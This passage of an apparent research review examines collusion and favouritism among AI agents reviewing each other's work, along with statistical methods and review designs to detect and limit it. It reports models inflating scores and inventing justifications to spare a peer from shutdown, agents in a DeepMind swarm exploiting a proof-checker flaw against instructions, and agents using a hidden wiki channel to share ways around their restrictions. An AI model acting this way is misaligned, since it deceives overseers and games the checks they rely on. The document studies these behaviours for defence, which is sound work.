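| Shared discussion | 89.2% | 93.5% | 26.2% |

Requiring an acknowledgement made matters worse, perhaps because the executor could acknowledge criticism without acting on it. The second change, a discussion, solved slightly more problems than the original pipeline, although correct criticism changed the answer less often. Accuracy therefore depends on more than the uptake of criticism. The discussion also used about 50% more text than the pipeline and had different approval rules, so its advantage may have several causes.

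An operator could easily mistake ignored criticism for collusion. If a reviewer spots an error but the wrong answer goes through unchanged, the record may look as if the reviewer gave in to an ally. To tell the difference, the operator needs to check whether the reviewer ever approved the answer.

When a design makes criticism harder to ignore, agents also give in more often to mistaken criticism. When a reviewer wrongly objected to a correct answer, agents kept the answer 92% of the time in the pipeline and 71% of the time in the shared discussion. Yang and colleagues did not separate ordinary solutions from unusual ones. Unusual solutions seem likely to attract more mistaken objections, and if so, the shared discussion would put them at greater risk of being dropped.

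### A higher score to keep a peer running

A reviewer may also inflate a score because of the consequences for the author. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, asked models to assess another AI agent whose work deserved a poor result. The models could learn from the material they received that a poor result would lead to the other agent's shutdown. They also learned how well they had worked with that agent before. Nobody told the models to protect the other agent, but they sometimes gave it a better score than its work deserved.

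Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct so that the other agent would pass. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team does not know why models do this. Possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of training data and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training.

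The other agent offered nothing in return, so this is favouritism without an exchange. Models protected even uncooperative agents, but they gave more protection to agents that had cooperated with them, which can look like reciprocity.

An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and found effects in the same direction in most scenarios, although the size differed considerably for Gemini 3 Flash. In another test with four models, the reviewer assessed a human employee who would be fired after a poor result. The models protected the human about as much as the AI agent, which is evidence against special loyalty among AI systems. The overall rates in both studies include other protective behaviour, so they don't measure how common inflated scores are.

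These experiments involved weak work and no competitors. If only the highest-scoring agents stayed in service, an inflated score for a weak agent could displace a stronger one, but this is an inference.

### Telling these causes from collusion

An operator can identify the cause of unwarranted approvals by having agents review the same submissions again with one condition changed. The submissions should include planted faults, so that the operator can tell a drop in approvals of faulty work from a general increase in harshness. The table gives the predicted effect of each change on unwarranted approvals. Learned leniency is the habit, seen in Cahyono's agents, of accepting anyone's work once acceptance had earned points.

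| Cause | Hide the author | Change the reviewer's model family | Remove memory | End repeated contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal approval | Fewer | Little change | Fewer | Fewer |
| Learned leniency | No change | Little change | Fewer | No change |
| Self-preference | Little change | Fewer | No change | No change |
| Correlated errors | No change | Somewhat fewer | No change | No change |
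| Protecting a peer | Fewer | Depends on the model | Fewer, if a good history was the reason | Little change |

**Hiding the author.** A reviewer can't return a favour if it doesn't know whose work it is reading, so removing names helps test for reciprocity. If approvals stay high when names are hidden, the more likely explanations are self-preference, shared mistakes or general leniency. The test fails if allies can identify each other's work another way. The human ring that Littman described did this by sharing titles. A fall in approvals doesn't prove reciprocity, because hiding the author also removes in-group bias and the motive to protect a particular peer.

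Replacing the reviewer with a model from a different family also replaces the partner, which alone could end an exchange of favours. The new model should therefore receive the old reviewer's full record. Correlated errors may persist after the change, since the judges in Kohli's panel came from seven families and still shared many mistakes.

The operator must also separate family preference from differences in quality and strictness. *Who Judges Matters* does this with a crossed design, in which judges from each family score work from every family but never their own output. Suppose a judge from family X gives an average of 8 to X's work and 7 to Y's, while a judge from family Y gives 7 and 6. The first judge is more generous and X's work is better, but the gap is one point for both judges, so there is no sign of family preference. If the judge from Y gave both families 6.5, the gaps would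 differ by a point, and at least one judge would be favouring its own family, though the scores alone can't show which.

If approvals continue after a complete memory wipe, the agents can't be returning earlier favours. If approvals stop, they depended on something in the agents' memory, but not necessarily on a bargain. Cahyono's complete wipes ended mutual acceptance, but this doesn't show whether the agents had been trading approvals or had only learned that accepting benefited them.

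**Ending repeated contact** tests whether a reviewer approves work in the hope of a return or has learned to be lenient. The reviewer keeps its memory but assesses work by strangers, and the operator tells it that they will never review its own work. It should become stricter if it was hoping for a return, but not if it has learned to be lenient. When Cahyono replaced one partner, the remaining agent still accepted most of the newcomer's work, but that only approximates this test because the two went on reviewing each other. In-group bias could also keep the reviewer lenient if it still regards the strangers as members of its group.

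To learn whether any of these causes harms strong work, the operator would also have to include excellent submissions by outsiders, some conventional and some unusual, and compare how often reviewers reject each kind. All of these tests require rerunning reviews. An operator with only past records must rely on statistical tests, which have more trouble separating the causes.

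## What has been observed in large groups of working agents

Most of the experiments so far gave agents a fixed partner, a scoring system or a list of dishonest moves to choose from. Larger groups working on shared projects can show whether favouritism appears when nobody sets it up. One reported example is PyBot, an experiment run from 5 to 13 November 2026 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

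### Exchanged approvals in PyBot

PyBot's agents submitted changes to shared code, and the merge rules barred them from approving their own. Some agents exchanged approvals, which satisfied the rules without ensuring that anyone had checked the code. The group merged more than 8,500 changes in nine days. This description is based on a secondhand account of Hugging Face's report of 25 November.

A ban on self-approval guarantees only that a second agent takes part. If two agents each have twenty changes waiting and each approves the other's without reading them, all forty merges comply with the ban. Two agents that approve every change they see, like the silent pair described earlier, could leave the same record without intending to favour each other.

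Observations like this can show that a behaviour arises outside a game built to produce it, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens. The figure of 8,500 counts merged changes, not exchanged approvals, and does not measure the quality of the code. Measuring the damage would require testing the changes approved in an exchange and comparing them with changes that an independent reviewer had examined. Many of the changes approved in an exchange may have been fine, as most of the unsupported acceptances in the pair game were.

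### A hundred agents proving theorems

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published on 3 September 2026, followed individual agents more closely. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical statements, ranging from simple exercises to open conjectures. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library of accepted proofs. Their instructions forbade any attempt to get around the checker.

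After 57 minutes the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic checker that let worthless proofs through. The system added every accepted proof to the library, so other agents could study and copy the method. Within another 27 minutes, the group had used the flaw to get proofs accepted for the remaining 34 problems.

The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

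| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62 | Never learned that the flaw existed |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 refused to use it and 14 cheated. The other 62 did not know about it, so their not cheating is not evidence of honesty.

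The converts behaved much like the agents in the pair game, who dropped a rule after losing points by following it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* quotes one agent that saw others cheat without consequence and concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". The scoring added to the pressure to cheat. Kumari (2026) explains in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the first accepted submission locked a problem permanently, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and lose the problem to a fake one.

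Some agents reported the cheating although nobody had told them to audit their peers, which is evidence in the other direction. One agent, called prover-beta, lost a difficult problem, examined the library and found out why. It warned three peers in private, filed formal bug reports and wrote in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until someone restored the system's integrity. Another, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw with its own test, declined to exploit it and posted a public warning. Others asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems, and several proposed repairs to the checker.

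These agents checked each other's work carefully although they were not reviewers, but they also benefited from doing so. Once a cheat's proof was accepted, the other agents could no longer claim that problem, so they had a reason to expose the cheat. In the pair game, by contrast, an agent usually earned points by accepting its partner's work. Competition may therefore make agents check each other more closely, although it also gives them a motive for sabotage. The complaints in DeepMind's study were accurate, and other agents could confirm them by examining the proof, but a hostile review of a research paper is harder to verify.

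Clark's account also shows that an agent can both report a flaw and exploit it. At least two of the agents that cheated, prover-zeta and prover-iota, sent the organisers technical descriptions of the weakness. A third agent, prover-phi, guessed that the exercise was a test of alignment, that is, of whether AI systems behave as their developers intend. If other agents suspected the same, some may have behaved better than they would in ordinary work.

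The audits did not stop the cheating. Agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author, and the researchers read their complaints only after the experiment had ended.

According to The Next Web, the same behaviour appeared in independent runs. But the counts in the table come from one run in which all 100 agents used the same model, so they don't measure what share of agents in general would cheat or object.

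DeepMind's study also did not require agents to vote for each other's work, since an automatic checker accepted the proofs. The study therefore shows agents copying a successful cheat, but it is not evidence that they approve each other's work too easily.

It comes closer to supporting the second claim, that good work loses its place. Cheating agents used fake proofs to claim 34 problems, nearly half of the set, and some honest agents lost problems they were working on. But the set included conjectures that nobody had ever proved, so many of the 34 might have stayed unsolved in an honest run. The number of genuine proofs that the cheats displaced is unknown. Unlike a ring, the cheats won by being faster and did not judge anyone else's work.

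### Messages outside the official channels

The library and messages that spread the cheat also let other agents find it and object. The Indian Express reports the researchers' warning that agents deprived of legitimate channels may set up hidden ones. Clark describes a June 2026 incident in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and were supposed only to read web pages, found a way to post on an obscure German wiki. They left about 18,000 messages there, asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident.

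These agents were helping each other cheat on a task, not approving each other's work. The incident is still relevant to review, because an observer who sees only the official messages may miss a bargain that two agents made elsewhere.

### Research groups run by agents

Agents4Science was the first venue to require AI authorship, according to its organisers' page, *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025*, and it relied on AI-driven peer review. In a longer experiment, from 19 August to 12 November 2026, nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories published and discussed papers on the platform Agent alphaXiv. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), reports that they produced 936 studies and exchanged almost 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms. One laboratory launched a journal in which agents served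 as authors, editors and reviewers.

The journal's reviewers examined the code that came with each paper and reran experiments on the original data, which exposed errors that weren't apparent from the text. Agents on the platform also publicly withdrew mistaken claims, and their communities gave failed experiments the same standing as successful ones. This is the opposite of rubber-stamping, though the account doesn't include an acceptance rate or the number of reviews that were this thorough.

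Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ*, a Vietnamese report on the same experiment, says that when important review comments were checked against code and data, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases, or about half. The report does not make clear whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers'. All 156 cases involved important criticism, so the share for ordinary papers could be much lower.

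Two AI judges then compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar papers by people, without knowing which were which. The agents' papers scored higher for experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) and for how well the evidence supported the claims (9.32 against 7.23). The human papers scored higher for novelty (7.45 against 7.05) and significance (7.34 against 7.04). Self-preference could still have raised the agents' scores, because hiding the author's name removes little of it. The agents' lead in rigour is therefore less convincing than if people had judged the papers.

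Kiến Thức also reports that the agents tended to cite work from their own group. This could be in-group bias, but a laboratory that works on one topic has good reason to cite its own earlier results. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking how often agents overlooked equally relevant papers from other laboratories. Even if the agents were biased, citing a paper is a much weaker favour than approving it.

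The agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. They might do this because reviewers reward safe work, a concern raised in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, or because language models tend to propose such ideas whoever reviews them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. People also set the general research directions and budgets. According to Kiến Thức, nobody has fully verified how much people intervened, so some of these choices may not have been the agents' own.

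### No documented case of a strong agent shut out

The press accounts of Agent alphaXiv and of DeepMind's experiment contain no case in which agents repeatedly rejected a strong contributor. Such cases may exist in other projects, or in review records that nobody has searched for them. Agent alphaXiv's organisers have published the manuscripts, code, data, reviews and messages, so other researchers could search them for such cases.

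A run of rejections would not be enough to show that a ring exists. In the NeurIPS comparison described earlier, one committee rejected almost 60% of the papers that the other had accepted. If honest reviewers rejected good work that often, and each decision were independent, an author of three good papers would have about a 22% chance (0.6³) of having all three rejected. Among fifty such authors, this would happen to about eleven even without a ring. A convincing case would need an independent measure of the rejected work's quality, such as hidden tests, and evidence that the same reviewers accepted weaker work from others.

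Agents may also have had few chances to form lasting alliances or grudges. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes systems of many agents as still at an early stage. Its researchers find that agents work well together when one can use another like a tool, with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle to treat each other as separate, long-lived peers with their own goals. A reviewer that starts afresh for each submission can't develop a grudge against a particular author, although it can still be biased against that author's kind of work.

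### Who reviews agent-written code

A person still checked most agent-written pull requests (proposed code changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub in mid-2025. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* describes a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 of these requests, made from May to July 2025 in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). In 78.9%, a single developer reviewed the agent's work and made any further edits. The share was close to nine in ten when it included cases where one developer reviewed the work but changed nothing.

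That developer may not have been an independent reviewer. In the routine that Help Net Security describes, the same person gives the agent its task, opens the result, edits a few lines and merges it. But that person does not need the agent's approval in return, so two agents can't exchange approvals by themselves.

Projects merged pull requests at about the same rate whether one person handled them (81.2%) or several did (80.3%). But the pull requests handled by one person included more new features, and those handled by several included more repairs. The study didn't track how much of the merged code later failed.

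Other studies find less evidence of human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agent-written pull requests had a recorded review. The table compares who wrote those reviews with who reviewed human-written pull requests in the same projects.

| Recorded reviewers | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| AI agents and people | 34.3% | 21.9% |
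| People only | 8.1% | 25.2% |

Multiplied by 71%, these shares imply that about 30% of all agent-written pull requests have a recorded human review and about 41% have reviews only from agents. A developer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, so these figures don't contradict Raida and Hou's result. They also don't show that human review has declined since mid-2025, because a paper from 2026 may use older pull requests.

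About 26% of the human comments on agent-written code were commands that steered an agent, compared with 1.6% on human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) likewise cites research in which people often supervised the agent instead of independently inspecting its code. In a study summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), people intervened in a smaller share of agent-written pull requests than of human-written ones. When people do engage, though, they may look harder. Another study cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, of 278,790 review conversations, found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

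*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) calls it "closed-loop AI review" when agents both write and review a change, although a person may also have reviewed it without being observed. Some products, including Copilot and Codex, appear in both roles. A product that reviews its own output could show self-preference or repeat its own mistakes, even if the same two agents are never paired more than once.

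Merge rates give no sign that agent reviewers approve changes without scrutiny. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests, projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by agents and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. Contributors also abandoned more of the pull requests reviewed only by agents (34.9% against 21.6%). The study attributes this to noisy feedback that gave developers little to act on. People may also review the changes they already want and leave the rest to agents. A low merge rate doesn't mean that the agents rejected the work, because a person may have made the final decision or never returned to the pull request.

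## How a ring can be found in review records

Merge rates are poor evidence of favouritism because they don't show who reviewed whose work. An operator with a full review log can look for a ring directly, but needs to separate favouritism from real differences in the quality of the work.

### From a log to a table of approvals

The log needs one row per review, giving the reviewer, the author, the submission and the verdict. If hidden tests or another independent check exist, their result goes in the same row. The operator drops any reviews of an agent's own work, then counts how many of each author's submissions each reviewer approved. In a made-up log, four agents each review ten submissions from every other agent:

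| Approvals out of ten | A's work | B's work | C's work | D's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | – | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Reviewer B | 10 | – | 4 | 5 |
| Reviewer C | 6 | 5 | – | 6 |
| Reviewer D | 5 | 6 | 6 | – |

Agents A and B approved 19 of each other's 20 submissions (95%) but only 20 of the 40 from agents C and D (50%), a gap of 45 percentage points. C and D approved 22 of the 40 submissions from A and B (55%), so the quality of A and B's work probably doesn't explain the 95% rate.

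With many agents, the operator can summarise the table as a network, drawing a link from a reviewer to an author when the reviewer approves most of that author's work. Reciprocity, *r*, is the share of links that run in both directions. It is high in any lenient group, because two agents that approve nearly everyone will also approve each other. Garlaschelli and Loffredo, in *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed networks*, correct for this with

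ρ = (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a*),

where *a* is the share of possible links that exist. A value of 0 means that agents return approvals no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they return every approval. Two made-up groups of ten agents, each with 90 possible links, show the difference:

| Group | Links | Links returned | *r* | *a* | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 72 | 60 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
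| Strict | 18 | 14 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

Raw reciprocity is slightly higher in the lenient group, but only the strict group has much more reciprocity than expected by chance. The calculation should include only pairs that reviewed each other, because otherwise a missing link might mean that no review took place.

*Patterns of link reciprocity in directed, signed networks* (2024) argues that this correction's benchmark is too simple because it treats every link as equally likely. If the best authors are also the most lenient reviewers, they will often approve each other without trading approvals. A stricter benchmark would shuffle the links at random while keeping the number that each agent gives and receives. Neither benchmark detects a ring whose approvals run in a cycle (A approves B, B approves C, and C approves A), so the operator should also count short cycles.

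### Why raw approval rates mislead

Suppose a fair reviewer approves 95% of correct work and 15% of incorrect work, whoever wrote it. One group's work is correct 80% of the time and the other's 50%. With 200 submissions from each group, the reviewer's record looks like this:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work approved | 152 of 160 (95%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Incorrect work approved | 6 of 40 (15%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
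| All work approved | 158 of 200 (79%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |

Suppose a reviewer favours no one and approves 95% of correct work and 15% of incorrect work. If 80% of one group's work is correct and 50% of another's is, the reviewer approves 24 percentage points more of the first group's work, because (0.95 − 0.15) × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.24. Comparing the groups' approval rates separately for correct and incorrect work removes this gap.

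Raw rates can also hide favouritism. Suppose the reviewer's allies belong to the weaker group, and the reviewer approves 63% of their incorrect work while treating everything else fairly. It then approves 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.63 = 79% of its allies' work, the same rate as for the stronger group.

The operator therefore needs to compare reviewers' mistakes on work from allies and from outsiders. Reviewers are too easy on allies if they approve incorrect work more often when it comes from an ally. If they reject correct work more often when it comes from an outsider, they may be keeping good work out. This second comparison doesn't show that the best work is being rejected, because the label "correct" covers both routine and excellent repairs.

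Even these comparisons can mislead if one group's errors are harder to spot. A fair reviewer will miss subtle errors more often than obvious ones, so the operator should compare errors that are similarly hard to spot.

The operator must also choose the suspected ring without using the verdicts that will be used to test it. Otherwise, any two agents that often approved each other by chance would appear to be colluding. The operator can, for example, pick suspects from the first half of the log and test them on the second half.

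Good agents make few mistakes, so the log may contain too little incorrect work to test. A test needs about 70 incorrect submissions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the approval rate for incorrect work from 15% to 35%, at the usual 5% significance level. If 13% of the work is incorrect, as in the pair game, each group needs about 540 reviews, and more if a few reviewers supply most of the verdicts.

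### What to do without ground truth

In a blind re-review, new reviewers judge the same submissions without seeing the authors' names. Suppose the original reviewers approved 79% of their allies' work and 55% of outsiders' work. If the new reviewers approve 78% and 54%, the gap probably reflects quality. If they approve 58% and 55%, favouritism is the more likely explanation.

A few reversed verdicts are weak evidence of a ring, because honest committees often disagree, as the NeurIPS experiments described earlier showed. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), who report the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, also suggest that decisions become more arbitrary as a conference becomes more selective. A highly selective venue may therefore reject a lot of strong work even without a ring.

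Another language model can do the second review cheaply, but it may recognise an author's style, prefer its own kind of output or share the first reviewers' mistakes. In the conference that Zhou and colleagues simulated, the grader and the reviewers all ran on the same DeepSeek model. The grader's scores correlated at 0.83 with the quality levels built into the papers. But if the grader and the reviewers misjudged the same papers, the reviewers would look more accurate than they were. People could help to reveal shared errors by checking a random sample of the grader's scores, including some for rejected outsiders.

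The operator can plant work of known quality, submitting it under an ally's name to some reviewers and an outsider's name to others. Because the work is identical, a difference in approval must come from the name or from chance. However, agents may recognise the test and behave better than usual, and planted bugs may be easier to find than natural ones. Excellent work is also much harder to plant than faulty work, because someone must first produce it and confirm that it is excellent.

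Assigning reviews at random can help show whether an agent favours a partner or only picks the partner's best work to review. Either habit may lead it to approve nearly everything it reviews by that partner. Under random assignment, its approval rate for the partner's work should fall to that of other reviewers if it was only picking the best work, and stay higher if it favours the partner. However, some reviewers will get work they don't understand, and allies in a large pool will rarely be assigned each other's work, which leaves few reviews to compare.

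Random assignment also allows a test for sabotage. A saboteur can lower the scores of strong rivals and raise those of weak ones, so that the average score it gives looks normal. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) therefore tests whether reviewers' rankings of other people's work improve the final position of their own submissions more than chance would. This tests for manipulation across the whole group and doesn't identify individual saboteurs.

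The test assumes that an honest reviewer's tastes are unrelated to its own submission. Language models may violate this assumption. For example, an agent that writes short proofs may sincerely rank long ones lower, and the test could flag that preference as sabotage. Stelmakh and colleagues show that the test still limits false alarms under some violations, but they did not design it for language models.

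### Looking for rings in bids

At a conference, colluders leave traces before they write any reviews, because they have to bid for each other's papers. An agent pipeline has data similar to these bids if reviewers can choose their work from a queue.

In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) turned reviewers' bids into a network. They linked one reviewer to another if the first had bid on at least one of the second's papers, so a ring should appear as an unusually dense cluster. They added artificial rings to two datasets, one with real bids from the AAMAS 2021 conference and one with synthetic bids, and tried several existing methods for finding dense clusters.

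The methods often failed. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the group flagged by the best method had an average overlap of only 31% with the true ring, measured as the number of reviewers in both groups divided by the number in at least one. At that overlap, if the method flagged ten reviewers, fewer than five would be colluders.

Rings are hard to detect partly because honest specialists also bid on each other's papers. The synthetic dataset contained honest groups of four in which everyone bid on every paper by the others. But the methods also missed rings denser than any honest group of the same size, because the size of the ring was not known in advance. In the AAMAS data, they did not reliably detect a ring of 16 whose members made 80% of the possible bids on each other's papers. Even so, 30% of the ring's papers were assigned to a reviewer from the ring, and 54%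 of members had at least one paper reviewed by another member.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem with language-model reviewers. They tested detectors on one honest conference and two with collusion, each with 140 reviewers. The table gives the number of colluders found and the number of reviewers flagged, and fractional counts are averages.

| Method and bids used | With 18 colluders | With 47 colluders |
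|---|---|---|
| Densest cluster, all positive bids | 16 found, 89 flagged | 42 found, 77 flagged |
| Fraudar, all positive bids | 15 found, 97 flagged | 41 found, 101 flagged |
| TellTail, only "Very High" bids | 3.2 found, 4.2 flagged | 5.9 found, 7.4 flagged |

With 18 colluders, the first method found nearly all of them, but 82% of the reviewers it flagged were honest. Picking reviewers at random would have been only slightly worse, with 87% honest. When only the strongest bids were used, most of the flagged reviewers were colluders, but more than four fifths of the ring was missed.

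A colluder can also disguise a bid that doesn't fit its interests by bidding on similar papers. Xing and Brian compare detectors by how many reviewers a programme chair has time to examine. This standard is practical for an operator too, because a detector that flags 89 agents is of little use to someone with time to investigate ten.

### Removing a suspected ring's reviews

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction charges each bidder for the loss it causes the others, calculated by comparing the outcome with and without that bidder. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, apply the same comparison to a suspected ring. They delete all of the members' reviews but keep the members' papers in the competition, then choose the accepted papers again.

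Their first measure is the number of accepted papers the group loses when its reviews are removed, as a percentage of all places. The second is the total rise in outsiders' mean scores. In the earlier example of two papers competing for one place, suppose the ally and both saboteurs belong to the suspected ring. Without their reviews, the ring member's paper falls from 7.0 to 6.0 and the outsider's rises from 6.5 to 8.0. The ring loses the only place, so the first measure is 100% and the second is 1.5 points.

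A third measure is how much the scores of the group's own papers disagree, since a mix of inflated and honest reviews spreads the scores out. It uses the original reviews without deleting any.

Removing any group's reviews changes some results. Rabinovitz and colleagues therefore repeat each calculation with 200 random groups of the same size. They flag the suspects only if

(1 + number of random groups scoring at least as high)/201

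is below 0.01, which allows at most one such group. In their tests, each measure wrongly flagged no more than 1% of honest groups. An operator who acts whenever any of the three raises an alarm could wrongly flag up to 3%.

That guarantee assumes an honest group resembles a random one. Honest specialists may all value the same kind of work, and agents running on the same model may share preferences and mistakes. Either group could stand out from random reviewers without colluding. For agents, a fairer comparison would use random groups with the same mix of models and specialities.

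Rabinovitz and colleagues tested the measures by adding artificial collusion to scores from ICLR 2021, which had 2,594 submissions. The measure of harm to outsiders almost always detected sabotage once a ring had about 20 members. The measure of gains to the ring needed about 50 members, and the measure of disagreement needed at least 80. The measure of harm can't detect a ring that only promotes its own papers, so the measures work best together.

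Finding a ring without a list of suspects is harder. Rabinovitz and colleagues first grouped 6,385 reviewers by research interests and institutions. They took the ten most suspicious groups on each measure, then added or removed one reviewer at a time to make each group's score as high as possible. This gave one final group per measure. They combined these groups in three ways, but the strictest, which kept only reviewers found in all three groups, flagged fewer than 15 people and performed poorly. The other two were more useful:

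| Reviewers flagged | Share of the ring found | Share of flagged reviewers who collude |
|---|---|---|
| By any of the three measures | about 80% | about 55% |
| By at least two measures | about 20% | over 90% for larger rings |

The 55% figure can't apply to small rings. The broader method flagged about 150 reviewers even when the ring was small, so with a ring of ten, at most 7% of those flagged could be colluders. The narrower method gave statistically significant results in every trial only when the ring had about 120 members.

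These error rates come from favourable conditions. The public data don't identify reviewers, so Rabinovitz and colleagues assigned reviewer identities at random. They also drew each hidden ring from reviewers with similar profiles, the pattern their search looks for. The rings in the agent experiments had two to five members, far fewer than the rings these methods detect reliably. For such small groups, an operator would do better to examine repeated reviews between the same agents, as in the table of approvals.

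Operators with access to a model's internal activations can also look for collusion there. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports perfect detection in its main tests. However, Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, find that such detectors mostly respond to an instruction to collude. Without that instruction, their best detector's score fell from 1.00 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

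### What would show that a ring shut out the best work

Detecting a ring doesn't establish that it kept out the best work. A study that makes this claim should report at least:

- how it identified the ring, using evidence other than the verdicts under test
- the quality of every submission, including rejected ones, from a source independent of the reviewers
- how often the best outsiders' submissions were accepted, compared with allies' submissions of equal quality
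- the results of several honest reviews of the same submissions, to show how much decisions vary by chance
- which submissions took the places of the rejected ones, and how good they were
- whether the strong submissions would have been accepted without the ring's reviews

A comparison with honest reviews is needed because even a fair process rejects some strong work. Suppose honest reviewers reject 12 of 40 excellent submissions on average, and reviewers in a conference with a ring reject 18. If the decisions are independent, the number rejected by honest reviewers would typically vary by about three in either direction. Six extra rejections at a single conference would therefore be suggestive but not conclusive.

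The study should also report what happens to the best submissions separately from accepted value, which may barely change even when a few excellent papers lose their places. Li and colleagues have a strong basis for this test because each of their dishonest numerical conferences has a matched honest one. However, their main measures cover the whole accepted list, so they don't show whether the papers that lost their places were among the best or near the cutoff. Zhou and colleagues track the top 30 papers but don't simulate acceptance decisions.

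## Review designs that reduce collusion and protect strong work

Detectors often miss small collusion rings, so an operator has good reason to choose review rules that leave a ring little to gain. But a rule that stops allies from reviewing each other may exclude a paper's best-qualified reviewer, and one that ignores extreme scores may discard the score of the only reviewer who saw the paper's merit.

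### Limiting who reviews whom

Under random assignment, a reviewer's chance of being assigned an ally's paper shrinks as the pool grows, unless reviewers can bid for papers. But randomly assigned reviewers often know little about the subject. Conferences therefore usually give each reviewer–paper pair a similarity score for how well they match, and choose the assignment with the highest total score. A reviewer who knows how this method works can manipulate it.

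Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, assign papers to reviewers partly at random. The organisers cap the probability that a given reviewer gets a given paper, whatever the reviewer bids. A program finds the probabilities within those caps that give the highest expected similarity between reviewers and papers, then uses them to draw an assignment at random.

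Suppose a paper needs one more reviewer, and reviewer A has a similarity of 0.9 with the paper and reviewer B 0.6. Without a cap on the chance that a given reviewer is assigned to the paper, A is always chosen. With a cap of 50%, each is chosen half the time, and the expected similarity falls to 0.75, a loss of 17%. The loss is smaller when many reviewers are nearly as well qualified. On data from ICLR 2018, a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the best possible similarity. The cap also limits saboteurs who bid for a paper to block it.

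But a 50% cap does little against a ring. If four allies each have a 50% chance of getting the same paper, two of them review it on average. The chance that at least one ally gets the paper is at most the sum of their individual chances, so a cap of 2.5% would keep it at or below 10%. Li and colleagues derive a similar limit for bidding. To keep the chance below 10%, the conference must grant fewer than 2.6% of allies' bids for a ring of five, and fewer than 0.55% for a ring of 20.

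In a small pool, the operator can't put a low cap on every reviewer's chance of being assigned a given paper. If four of 49 possible reviewers must read each paper, their average chance of getting it is 4/49, or about 8%, so a cap below that can't apply to all of them. The operator can instead set low caps only for suspected allies.

The algorithm from Jecmen and colleagues can also keep closely associated reviewers off the same paper. This is computationally hard for arbitrary pairs, but the algorithm is efficient when the organisers divide reviewers into separate groups, such as institutions. An operator could group agents by model family instead, which should make a panel's mistakes less alike, although the judges in Kohli's study shared many mistakes across families.

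Limiting how often two agents meet also weakens the incentive to keep a deal. The earlier condition for keeping one assumed that the two meet in every round. With *g* again as the gain from a favourable review, *w* as the cost of returning it and δ as the weight on the next round, agents that meet in only a share *q* of later rounds do best to keep the deal when

*q*(*g* − *w*)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *w*.

Suppose the giver of a favour loses 40% of what the recipient gains. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, returning the favour is worthwhile only if the two agents meet in at least 7.4% of rounds. If the giver loses only 8%, meeting in 1% of rounds is enough. Limiting how often the same agents meet therefore works poorly when reviewers lose little by inflating reviews, as is the case with language models. Such limits also do nothing about reviewers who are lenient towards everyone.

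A ban on short review cycles stops the most direct exchanges of approval. If A reviews B, B may not review A, and the operator can also rule out cycles of three. According to Li and colleagues' summary of work by Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein, such assignments are hard to compute but can be found in practice. The ban must cover more than one round, because otherwise A can approve B's work today and B can approve A's next week. In a small specialist group, the ban may exclude most of the qualified reviewers.

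Hiding the author's identity makes it harder for a reviewer to recognise an ally. The operator has to remove account names and revision histories as well as the name on the submission. Allies can still recognise each other if they agree on a signal, such as an unusual variable name. Anonymity also leaves most self-preference (a model's tendency to favour its own output) in place.

### Two groups that judge each other

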